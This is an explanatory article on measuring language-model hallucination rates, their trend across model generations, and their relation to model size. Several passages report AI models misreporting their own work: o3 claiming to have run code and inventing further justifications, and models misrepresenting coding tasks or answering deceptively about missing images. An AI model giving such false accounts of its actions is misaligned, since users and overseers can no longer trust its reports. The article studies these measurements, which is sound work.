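# Measured hallucination rates of language models and whether they fall with scale

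## What does a hallucination rate measure?

When a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. A hallucination rate is the share of answers, claims or questions on which this happens. In public arguments about hallucination, people often don't say which of the three they mean.

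In 2023, several heads of AI companies expected hallucination to be mostly gone within a couple of years. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi that June that it would be in "a much, much better place" after "a year and a half, two years", and that people would have stopped talking about it by then (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*). In October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that "we're going to largely eliminate hallucinations entirely", probably within two years (Economic Club of New York, 2023, transcript).

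Others gave shorter timelines. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), the AI critic Gary Marcus recalls that the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would go away in three months, then declined when Marcus put up $100,000. This is only Marcus's account. In April 2024 Raza Habib, head of the start-up Humanloop, said "Within a year" when pressed for a date (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). But Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable."

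Suleyman based his optimism on scale. He said each generation of models used ten times the computation of the one before, so greater accuracy was "quite predictable". Scale also commonly means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese-language hallucination benchmark, uses the word in this sense and compares larger and smaller models of one family. A developer can train a small model on so much text that it takes more computation than a bigger one, so whether hallucination falls with computation is a separate question from whether it falls with parameter count.

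Suleyman's forecast failed. In September 2025, a month before his two years ran out, OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) still called hallucination "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". Altman's forecast that people would stop talking about it had also failed. His prediction of a "much better place" is harder to score, since it depends on what is counted and who checks. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) also predicted significant improvement, but warned that a model that could predict which claims human checkers were likely to verify might learn to tell the truth only about those.

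Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared hallucination in models and people at a press briefing on 22 May 2025, during the company's first developer event (Gülen, *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, 2025). He began by saying "It really depends on how you measure it", a qualification that most retellings dropped. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes him as saying "I suspect that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans". He added that models do so in more surprising ways.

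A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions, the same access to a search engine, the same freedom to say "I don't know", and the same penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty matters for people too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that students bluff in written exams when a blank earns nothing. The comparison would also have to specify which people were tested. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, evaluators state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A claim about human hallucination should include at least these details.

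People and models also make different mistakes, so how they compare depends partly on which mistakes count. For example, people look worse if a wrong number of digits counts as a hallucination. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compares 620 hallucinated model answers from two test sets with the kinds of error that human writers make in Japanese. Only one answer had a wrongly converted character, a wrong number of digits, or a confused unit or period. The models typically swapped a name for another of the same type, such as one former prime minister for another. Some of the 620 answers came from a set that deliberately induces hallucinations, so they are weaker evidence about what models do unprompted.

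### What counts as a hallucination

The OpenAI post defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Many researchers also count unsupported statements, so their counts differ. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), drawing on earlier work, notes that an unsupported statement may not be an error if no source contradicts it or if the training data had the fact wrong.

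Three kinds of hallucination are worth keeping apart, because different tests catch them.

- **Contradicting the material at hand.** Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. There is one. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination, or a faithfulness error; the usual case is a summary that conflicts with the document it summarizes.
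- **Misstating a fact about the world.** The same model, asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the term factuality error for this kind, and notes that such errors need not be random guesses: models also repeat popular misconceptions.
- **Inventing an item or an action.** Three chatbots, asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, produced three titles that do not exist. Claude supplied a false citation for a legal filing in a lawsuit involving music publishers, Business Today reported. Models that use tools can also invent things they have done. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its GPT-5 models, records that the earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it had not. OpenAI reports those cases under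 deception, so they do not enter the hallucination rates in the same document.

The first two kinds can produce opposite results for the same sentence. Suppose a model summarizes a news story about a mayor and adds the mayor's correct age, which the story never mentions. Someone checking the summary against the story would count the age as unsupported, but someone checking it against facts about the world would mark it correct.

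### How the tests work

A closed-book test gives the model no documents or search, so it must answer from what it learned in training. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 specialist questions with short, exact answers, and tells the model that abstaining (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") is better than being wrong. That instruction may well change the result, so scores with and without it are not really comparable. A grounded test supplies a document and counts the claims in the model's answer that the document does not support. It measures reading more than knowledge, and a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

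Long answers need a different method, because a biography may make forty factual claims and get three wrong. A claim-level test splits the answer into separate factual claims and reports the share that are false or unsupported. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had o3 list every relevant claim in an answer. Another copy of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure.

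A hallucination rate measured per claim is lower than one measured per answer. If each claim has a probability *r* of being false, and errors are independent, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 2% and 30 claims, that probability is about 45%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower this figure, but it would still be far above 2%. A model can also reduce its claim-level rate by padding an answer with safe, obvious statements, without getting any of the hard facts right.

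Few evaluators could pay people to check all this, so another model usually does the grading. Jackson and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, after finding that it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. An answer of "25" counted as partially correct when the reference answer was 24.8, and choices like that affect the totals. OpenAI compared its grader for real ChatGPT conversations with human judges and found 75% agreement on whether claims were factual. After inspecting the disagreements, it concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors correctly than the people had. That may be right, but disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with an error rate that may be only a few percent. A comparison of two models under one grader is more reliable than either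 number alone, provided that the grader is equally strict with both, which is not obvious when o3 grades its own answers.

Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Habib's one-year forecast relied on calibration. He told Royle that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" after their initial training on text, and that later training on human preferences undoes it. But a well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. If it flatly states answers in which it has 30% confidence, it will mislead its user about seven times in ten. To avoid this, the model has to hedge or abstain when its confidence is low.

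### Three rates from one test

Results on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of about 4,000 short fact questions, show how much the way a hallucination rate is calculated matters. Each answer is right, wrong or an abstention. The GPT-5 system card gives results for two small reasoning models, o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI trained both by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. The OpenAI post adds their abstention rates. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

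| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than its successor, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put it first. But it attempted 99% of the questions and was wrong three times out of four, while its successor attempted 48% and declined the rest. On net, o4-mini's extra attempts added 2 percentage points of right answers and 49 of wrong ones. An accuracy score still rewards those attempts, which is part of OpenAI's explanation of why models guess.

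All three rates are called "hallucination rate". On SimpleQA, OpenAI divides by all questions, so the rate measures how often a question of this kind gets a false answer. Elsewhere in the same system card, "hallucination rate" means a share of claims. *FactNet* (2026), which tests models on 2,000 facts from a multilingual knowledge graph, divides by the questions that a model did not refuse. This rate is useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. By this measure, GPT-5-thinking-mini is wrong more often than right.

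Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially. Their rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, and it can be high even for a model that knows a lot. A model that got 99 questions right out of 100 and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the reverse measure, the share of such questions on which a model abstains. In its November 2026 results on a revised SimpleQA, two of the three frontier models still guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly.

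The choice of denominator affects the size of an improvement as well as the rate itself. From o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini, the rate fell by about two thirds out of all questions, or out of questions not answered correctly, but by only 29% out of attempted questions. The choice can also reverse a comparison with people. A hypothetical person who took SimpleQA without help, got 4% right and 6% wrong, and left the rest blank would have a hallucination rate of 6% out of all questions, compared with 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Out of attempted questions, the person's rate would be 60%, compared with the model's 54%. In this example, Amodei's remark would be false by the first measure and true by the second.

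The pattern also appears outside OpenAI's models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about entities in a knowledge graph. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave responses that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%. They abstained on the rest, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma.

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question is useless, yet its hallucination rate is zero as a share of all questions or of questions not answered correctly. As a share of attempted questions, its rate is undefined because it attempted none. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and the paper treats that much abstention as a problem in itself.

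A single score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones helps only partly. The index that Jackson and colleagues propose adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for an abstention, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. On the SimpleQA figures above, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that always abstains would score 0, higher than both. On AA-Omniscience itself, it would have ranked fourth among 36 models, though no real model came close to always abstaining. The two that abstained most still attempted 42% and 65% of the questions.

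## Have the rates fallen from one model generation to the next?

On most tests that have stayed the same long enough to allow a comparison, newer models hallucinate less than older ones, though the fall has not been steady. The reasoning models OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse than their predecessor on one of the company's own tests, and GPT-5.1 later did slightly worse than GPT-5. The size of the fall is harder to establish because evaluators tend to replace a test once scores on it get good, and much of the evidence comes from companies that test their own models.

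### Summaries of documents

The longest public record comes from a grounded test, the hallucination leaderboard that Vectara has run since 2023. Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from a company's own documents, gives each model articles to summarize using only the information in them. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the article supports it. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count against a model, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

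Rates on the original 1,000 articles fell sharply. When the leaderboard opened in November 2023, GPT-4 had the lowest rate, about 3%, and Google's PaLM Chat had the highest, about 27%. By 12 August 2025 the best models were at 0.6% to 1.1%, according to the copy of the table on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Some of that fall may be due to a change of detector, because Vectara had moved from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1. The differences between the top scores had also become too small to mean much, since 0.6% and 1.1% are only five summaries apart on 1,000 articles.

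In late 2025 Vectara started again with a new set of 7,731 articles. Some run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about half are complex, such as a passage from a chip manual about which input pins set the boot order. Rates were much higher on the new set, but Vectara re-tested many of the same models on this harder material, so the increase is not evidence that models had got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Google's new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13.6%, and the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had more than 10%. A March 2026 version of the table, quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, lists Amazon's Nova Micro among the top models at 5.5%.

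Surprisingly, flagship models did worse than cheap ones, and Vectara does not explain why. Summary length may be one reason. The instructions allow a summary up to a fifth as long as the article, and a model that writes more has more chances to add something unsupported. Reasoning models may also be more likely to draw inferences, which the instructions forbid. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) found no such weakness in reasoning models in its own test, where o3 and GPT-5 both scored 100 out of 100 for faithfulness and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 80. But every faithfulness score in HKU's table is a multiple of four, which suggests the test had only about 25 items.

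HHEM makes mistakes too. On FaithBench, a set of summaries annotated by people, even the best automatic detectors were right only about half the time. That result overstates how often they err, because the annotators concentrated on summaries where detectors disagreed with one another. Vectara has since built a second grader, FaithJudge, which gives a large language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked and then has it judge a new answer.

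Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It ended its announcement of the new leaderboard by recommending two of its own products, HHEM and a hallucination corrector. The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, avoids some of these weaknesses. Models respond to a request about a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and models from three companies judge the response. The judges reject answers that don't properly address the request, so a model can't do well with a short, safe reply. HHEM checks only whether the article supports the summary, so a summary that leaves out nearly everything of interest can pass.

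### The o3 regression

The clearest case of newer models doing worse is in OpenAI's own figures. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared both with its earlier reasoning model, o1, on PersonQA. PersonQA is a set of questions about people, with answers from public information. The last two rows below are calculated from the first two.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
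| Right (accuracy) | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (OpenAI's "hallucination rate") | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Unanswered | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |

OpenAI does not state the denominator in the card. The calculation assumes that it divided by all questions, as it does for SimpleQA.

The rate doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also got more questions right. Out of every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The drop in abstention is large enough to account for the whole rise in wrong answers, but whether it does depends on which questions o1 skipped. If they were no harder than the others, 29 more attempts at o1's error rate would have added only about 7 wrong answers. The other 10 would then mean that o3 was less reliable than o1 on the questions it attempted. More likely, o1 skipped the harder ones,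 in which case most of the rise comes from o3 attempting more questions. Only question-by-question results could show which explanation is right.

Fewer abstentions can't fully explain o4-mini's result, because it attempted 21 more questions per hundred than o1 and still got 11 fewer right. OpenAI expected this, reasoning that smaller models know less about the world. It explained o3's result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. That fits the table but doesn't explain why o3 makes more claims, and OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

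HKU's results suggest that the regression extended beyond PersonQA. On its scale for factual questions, where higher is better, o3 scored 49 and o4-mini 44, below GPT-4o at 53 and GPT-4.1 at 59. GPT-5 in thinking mode later scored 72.

Around the same time, the research lab Transluce reported a different problem with o3. It tested a pre-release version that could not run code and found that the model often claimed to have run some. When users questioned the result, o3 defended the claim with further fabrications, such as saying it had done the calculation on a laptop. Transluce suggested several causes. One was that reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers gives a model little reason to admit that it can't do something. Another was that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to guess when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

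PersonQA checks facts about people, not the model's account of its own work, so it would not detect any of this. OpenAI later built tests of whether models describe their work truthfully, and the results improved quickly. When OpenAI gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, o3 misrepresented what it had done in 47% of cases and GPT-5-thinking in 17%. When OpenAI asked about charts but removed the images, o3 answered deceptively in 87% of cases and GPT-5-thinking in 9%.

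### OpenAI's models since GPT-5

OpenAI reported a large recovery when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, GPT-5-thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. The grader agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. Random grading mistakes would tend to shrink a gap like this, so the improvement is probably real, but a grader biased toward GPT-5's writing style could exaggerate it.

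The improvement on SimpleQA, without web access, was much smaller. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for GPT-5-thinking. Accuracy rose by one point, so almost all of the gain came from abstaining on about 5% of the questions. The gain is also uncertain, because OpenAI reported o3's rate as 51% in April and 46% in August. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models, so the two figures may be for slightly different versions of o3.

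On three sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 whether browsing was on or off, so browsing does not explain why one improvement was so much larger than the other. I suspect the format matters more.

 A model that writes a biography can choose which facts to include, while a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact.

Search greatly lowers the absolute rates. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, the highest claim-level rate among seven models was 37.7%. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, none of the five models exceeded 5.7%.

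Hallucination rates then rose with GPT-5.1 before falling with GPT-5.2. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, gives the share of incorrect claims as 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error also rose, from 7.3% to 8.8%, and then fell to 5.8%. Aigazine describes the improvement in GPT-5.2 as 30 to 40 percent, but the figure depends on the baseline. GPT-5.2's share of responses with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's.

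For later models, OpenAI has mostly published relative improvements. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Such percentages can't be multiplied together to get a total fall since o3, because they come from different prompts and different lines of models.

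OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations to test for hallucination. OpenAI counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are far higher than in ordinary use.

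The relative result also needs some caution, because the test consists of cases where earlier models went wrong, and a new model could look better just by making different mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this effect elsewhere in the same card, explaining that older models do badly on a set of jailbreak prompts because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and mentioned the hallucination benchmark in particular.

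The tests for invented actions have less of this selection problem, and the newer model also does better on them. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra did.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026, and some developers who tried it complained of more hallucination, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The article appeared within hours of the launch, so it reports first impressions. These complaints are a reason to measure the hallucination rate, but they don't show that it rose.

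### Knowledge questions in late 2026

The best current comparison across companies is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. The definitions of hallucination rate and net score are unchanged. Artificial Analysis' summary includes only some of the figures for each leading model, but the others can be calculated from these using the definitions.

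| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 68% | about 59% | under 50% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | about 22% | about 5% | 2–4% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | about 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | 46 or lower |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, but it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. Per hundred questions, it gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon almost never guesses wrongly, but it answers at most half the questions correctly. Which of the three is best depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

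Scores from versions 1 and 1.1 are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Newer models have improved despite the harder test. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested on version 1 scored above zero, while the leader on version 1.1 scores 54.

The revision should affect the hallucination rate less than it affects accuracy, because the rate's denominator excludes questions that the model answers correctly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on version 1. Removing easy questions could hardly explain the drop from 88% to the 4% measured for Gemini 4 Argon. Within a year, Google's models appear to have become much more likely to abstain.

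The high scores are unlikely to come from training on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the public and private sets differed by only 0.2 points.

### Court filings and academic references

In 2024, Matthew Dahl, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran two tests of legal hallucination. In the first, GPT-3.5 hallucinated on 69% of specific questions about US federal court cases, and GPT-4 on 58%. The second tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search real legal documents before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, compared with 43% for GPT-4 alone, although some vendors had claimed to have eliminated hallucination. All of these systems are now several generations old.

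Studies of academic references also found a lower rate for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. William Walters and Esther Wilder reported in 2023 that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 supplied were fabricated, against 18% for GPT-4. A 2024 comparison by Mikaël Chelli and colleagues, whose figures Lenz quotes, found a smaller difference, with rates of 39.6% (55 of 139 references) for GPT-3.5 and 28.6% (34 of 119) for GPT-4. With samples that small, an 11-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. Google's Bard was clearly worse than either, at 91.4%.

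Meanwhile, the number of known court cases involving AI hallucinations has gone up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with material invented by AI, usually citations, and by late 2025 it held hundreds of cases. This count can't show whether models hallucinate more or less often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If such filings tripled while the rate per filing halved, the number of bad filings would still rise by half. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, so they probably catch a larger share than in 2023.

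## Do larger models hallucinate less?

Larger models usually hallucinate less than smaller ones from the same family, meaning a set of models that one developer trains in several sizes on similar data and with similar methods. Comparing models within a family comes closest to isolating the effect of size. Developers of open models publish parameter counts, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't, and tier names such as nano and mini give only a rough order of size. The main exceptions to the trend are popular misconceptions, which larger models once repeated more often, and made-up software packages, where size helps much less.

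### Popular misconceptions

The best-known evidence that larger models don't hallucinate less came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a closed-book test of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest of four GPT-3 models gave a true but uninformative answer, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters, said you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is likely given the training text. A model that gets better at predicting that text should produce more of them.

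As predicted, the larger models in each family were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

Abstention could explain part of the trend, because "I don't know" counted as truthful and the larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not abstain. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since no model did significantly better than guessing. Lin and colleagues had also used the largest GPT-3 model to filter out questions it consistently got right, which made that model look worse. GPT-Neo/J, which they did not use for filtering, showed a similar trend.

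The most convincing evidence came from a control in which Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. On these questions, truthfulness rose with size in every model family, so the larger models were not worse at answering questions in general.

By January 2025 the trend had disappeared. The TruthfulQA team reported in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that the most capable models now often scored highest. Scores seemed to improve with size even for base models, which have had no post-training, though the team was unsure whether this held for the original free-answer version. Chat models scored well above base models of the same general ability, which suggests that post-training accounted for much of the improvement, as Lin and colleagues had expected in 2021.

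Recent TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret, however. Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team replaced that version with a two-choice one and found that models scored similarly on both, so the models had probably not exploited the flaw much. The replacement has a similar weakness. According to *judging by the cover*, a simple classifier that sees only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, is right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

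### Short factual questions

On SimpleQA, whether larger models hallucinate less depends on the denominator used for the hallucination rate. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists results for three sizes of GPT-5. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| SimpleQA, no web access | GPT-5-thinking | GPT-5-thinking-mini | GPT-5-thinking-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
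| Right (accuracy) | 55% | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 40% | 26% | 31% |
| Abstained | 5% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 42% | 54% | 74% |

The largest model gives false answers to the largest share of questions because it attempts almost all of them, but its answers are correct more often than those of the smaller models. It has more factual knowledge but abstains much less often, which is not an inevitable result of its size.

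### Long answers

Most claim-level tests follow one of two methods. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model write biographies and reports the share of their claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE, published in 2024 with a set of prompts called LongFact, uses Google instead of a fixed source. A language model extracts the claims, runs five rounds of searches on each, and then judges whether the results support it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is deeper in a document.

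On FActScore prompts without browsing, OpenAI measured a claim-level hallucination rate of 3.7% for both GPT-5-thinking and its mini version, and 7.8% for nano. With browsing, the rates fell to 1.0% for the two larger models and 2.1% for nano. The two larger models tied even though mini gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA. This fits the idea that a model writing freely can stick to facts it has learned.

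*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined where errors occur in long answers. Six sizes of Qwen3, an open Chinese model family, answered prompts from LongFact++, an extended version of LongFact. Claude, with web search, then labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti fitted a curve to estimate the error rate at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. The last two rows are calculated from those estimates.

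| Qwen3 on LongFact++ | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, whole answer | 37.1% | 51.7% | 59.3% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 75.2% |
| Unsupported at the start | 63.0% | 38.3% | 26.5% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| Relative rise by the end | 13.9% | 48.5% | 86.6% | 96.6% | 82.1% | 152.8% |
| Unsupported at the end | 71.8% | 56.9% | 49.4% | 41.7% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
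| Rise in percentage points | 8.8 | 18.6 | 22.9 | 20.5 | 15.4 | 17.0 |

The title refers to the relative rise, which grew from about 14% to 153%. The 32B model still made far fewer errors than the 0.6B model at the start of an answer, at the end, and on average. Much of the growth in the relative rise comes from dividing by a smaller starting rate. In percentage points, the rise was smallest for the 0.6B model, which was wrong most of the time from the beginning. From 1.7B onwards, the percentage-point rise shows no upward trend.

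Chakrabarti found more snowballing, where one error makes the next more likely, in an 8B model than in a 0.6B model, even though the 8B model was less likely to err after either kind of claim. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 8B model made an unsupported claim 50% of the time after another unsupported one and 29% of the time after a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. For the 0.6B model, the rates were 80% and 74%, a ratio of 1.08.

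The proposed mechanism is more interesting than the title. For each possible next token, let δ be the log of the probability that the model gives it, minus the log of the probability that a stronger reference model gives it. The average squared disagreement then splits exactly into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part reflects how far the model is from the reference model on average. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, reflects how unevenly the two models disagree across the candidate tokens. Both shrink as models grow, but the first shrinks faster, so risk's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7B to 49% at 14B. When Chakrabarti reduced the risk during generation and held the average fixed, the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This method requires running the stronger model alongside, so it isn't a practical fix. Some of the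 improvement could also come from the stronger model's knowledge, since its probabilities determine which tokens become less likely.

The larger model did not do better on every prompt set. The 32B model had a lower share of supported claims than the 14B model on FActScore biographies (65.1% against 67.2%) and on entities from real chatbot conversations (37.1% against 42.3%). These reversals may be noise, because the sets contain only 64 and 48 prompts.

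Evidence is mixed on whether larger models hallucinate less when summarizing. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) used Vectara's detector to test small open models. It found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generally hallucinated less than smaller ones, though results were unstable at intermediate sizes. On Vectara's newer leaderboard, some cheap models hallucinated less than flagship models.

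### Conversations with citations

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is much harder than FActScore. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside the coding tasks, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so even a true claim counts as one if its citation is bad. For code, the rate is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function call.

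| Hallucination rate, no web search | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% |
| Research papers | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Medical guidelines | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Code | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% |

Hallucination rates fall with each step up in model size, but most of the improvement is in law and code. On medical guidelines, GPT-5 hallucinated no less often than GPT-5-mini. The average rate also falls with size across the Claude 4.5 models, from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus.

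Fan and colleagues tested web search only on two flagship models, so their results can't show whether size still matters once a model can search. Search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Both reductions are larger than the 13-point gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with invented references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of claims.

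### Invented packages and impossible requests

Models often write code that relies on packages, ready-made software that developers install from a public registry. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, someone registers a package name that models tend to invent and waits for developers to install it.

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Smaller models in a family tended to do worse. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models and found rates from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed among these newer models.

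The best commercial models had not improved, though, on GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 3.59% in the earlier study. The comparison may even favor the newer models, because Churilov's November revision checked package names against the live registries and stopped counting correct import statements as hallucinations. Those changes lowered every rate by about a fifth, and the second would probably lower the 2024 figures too.

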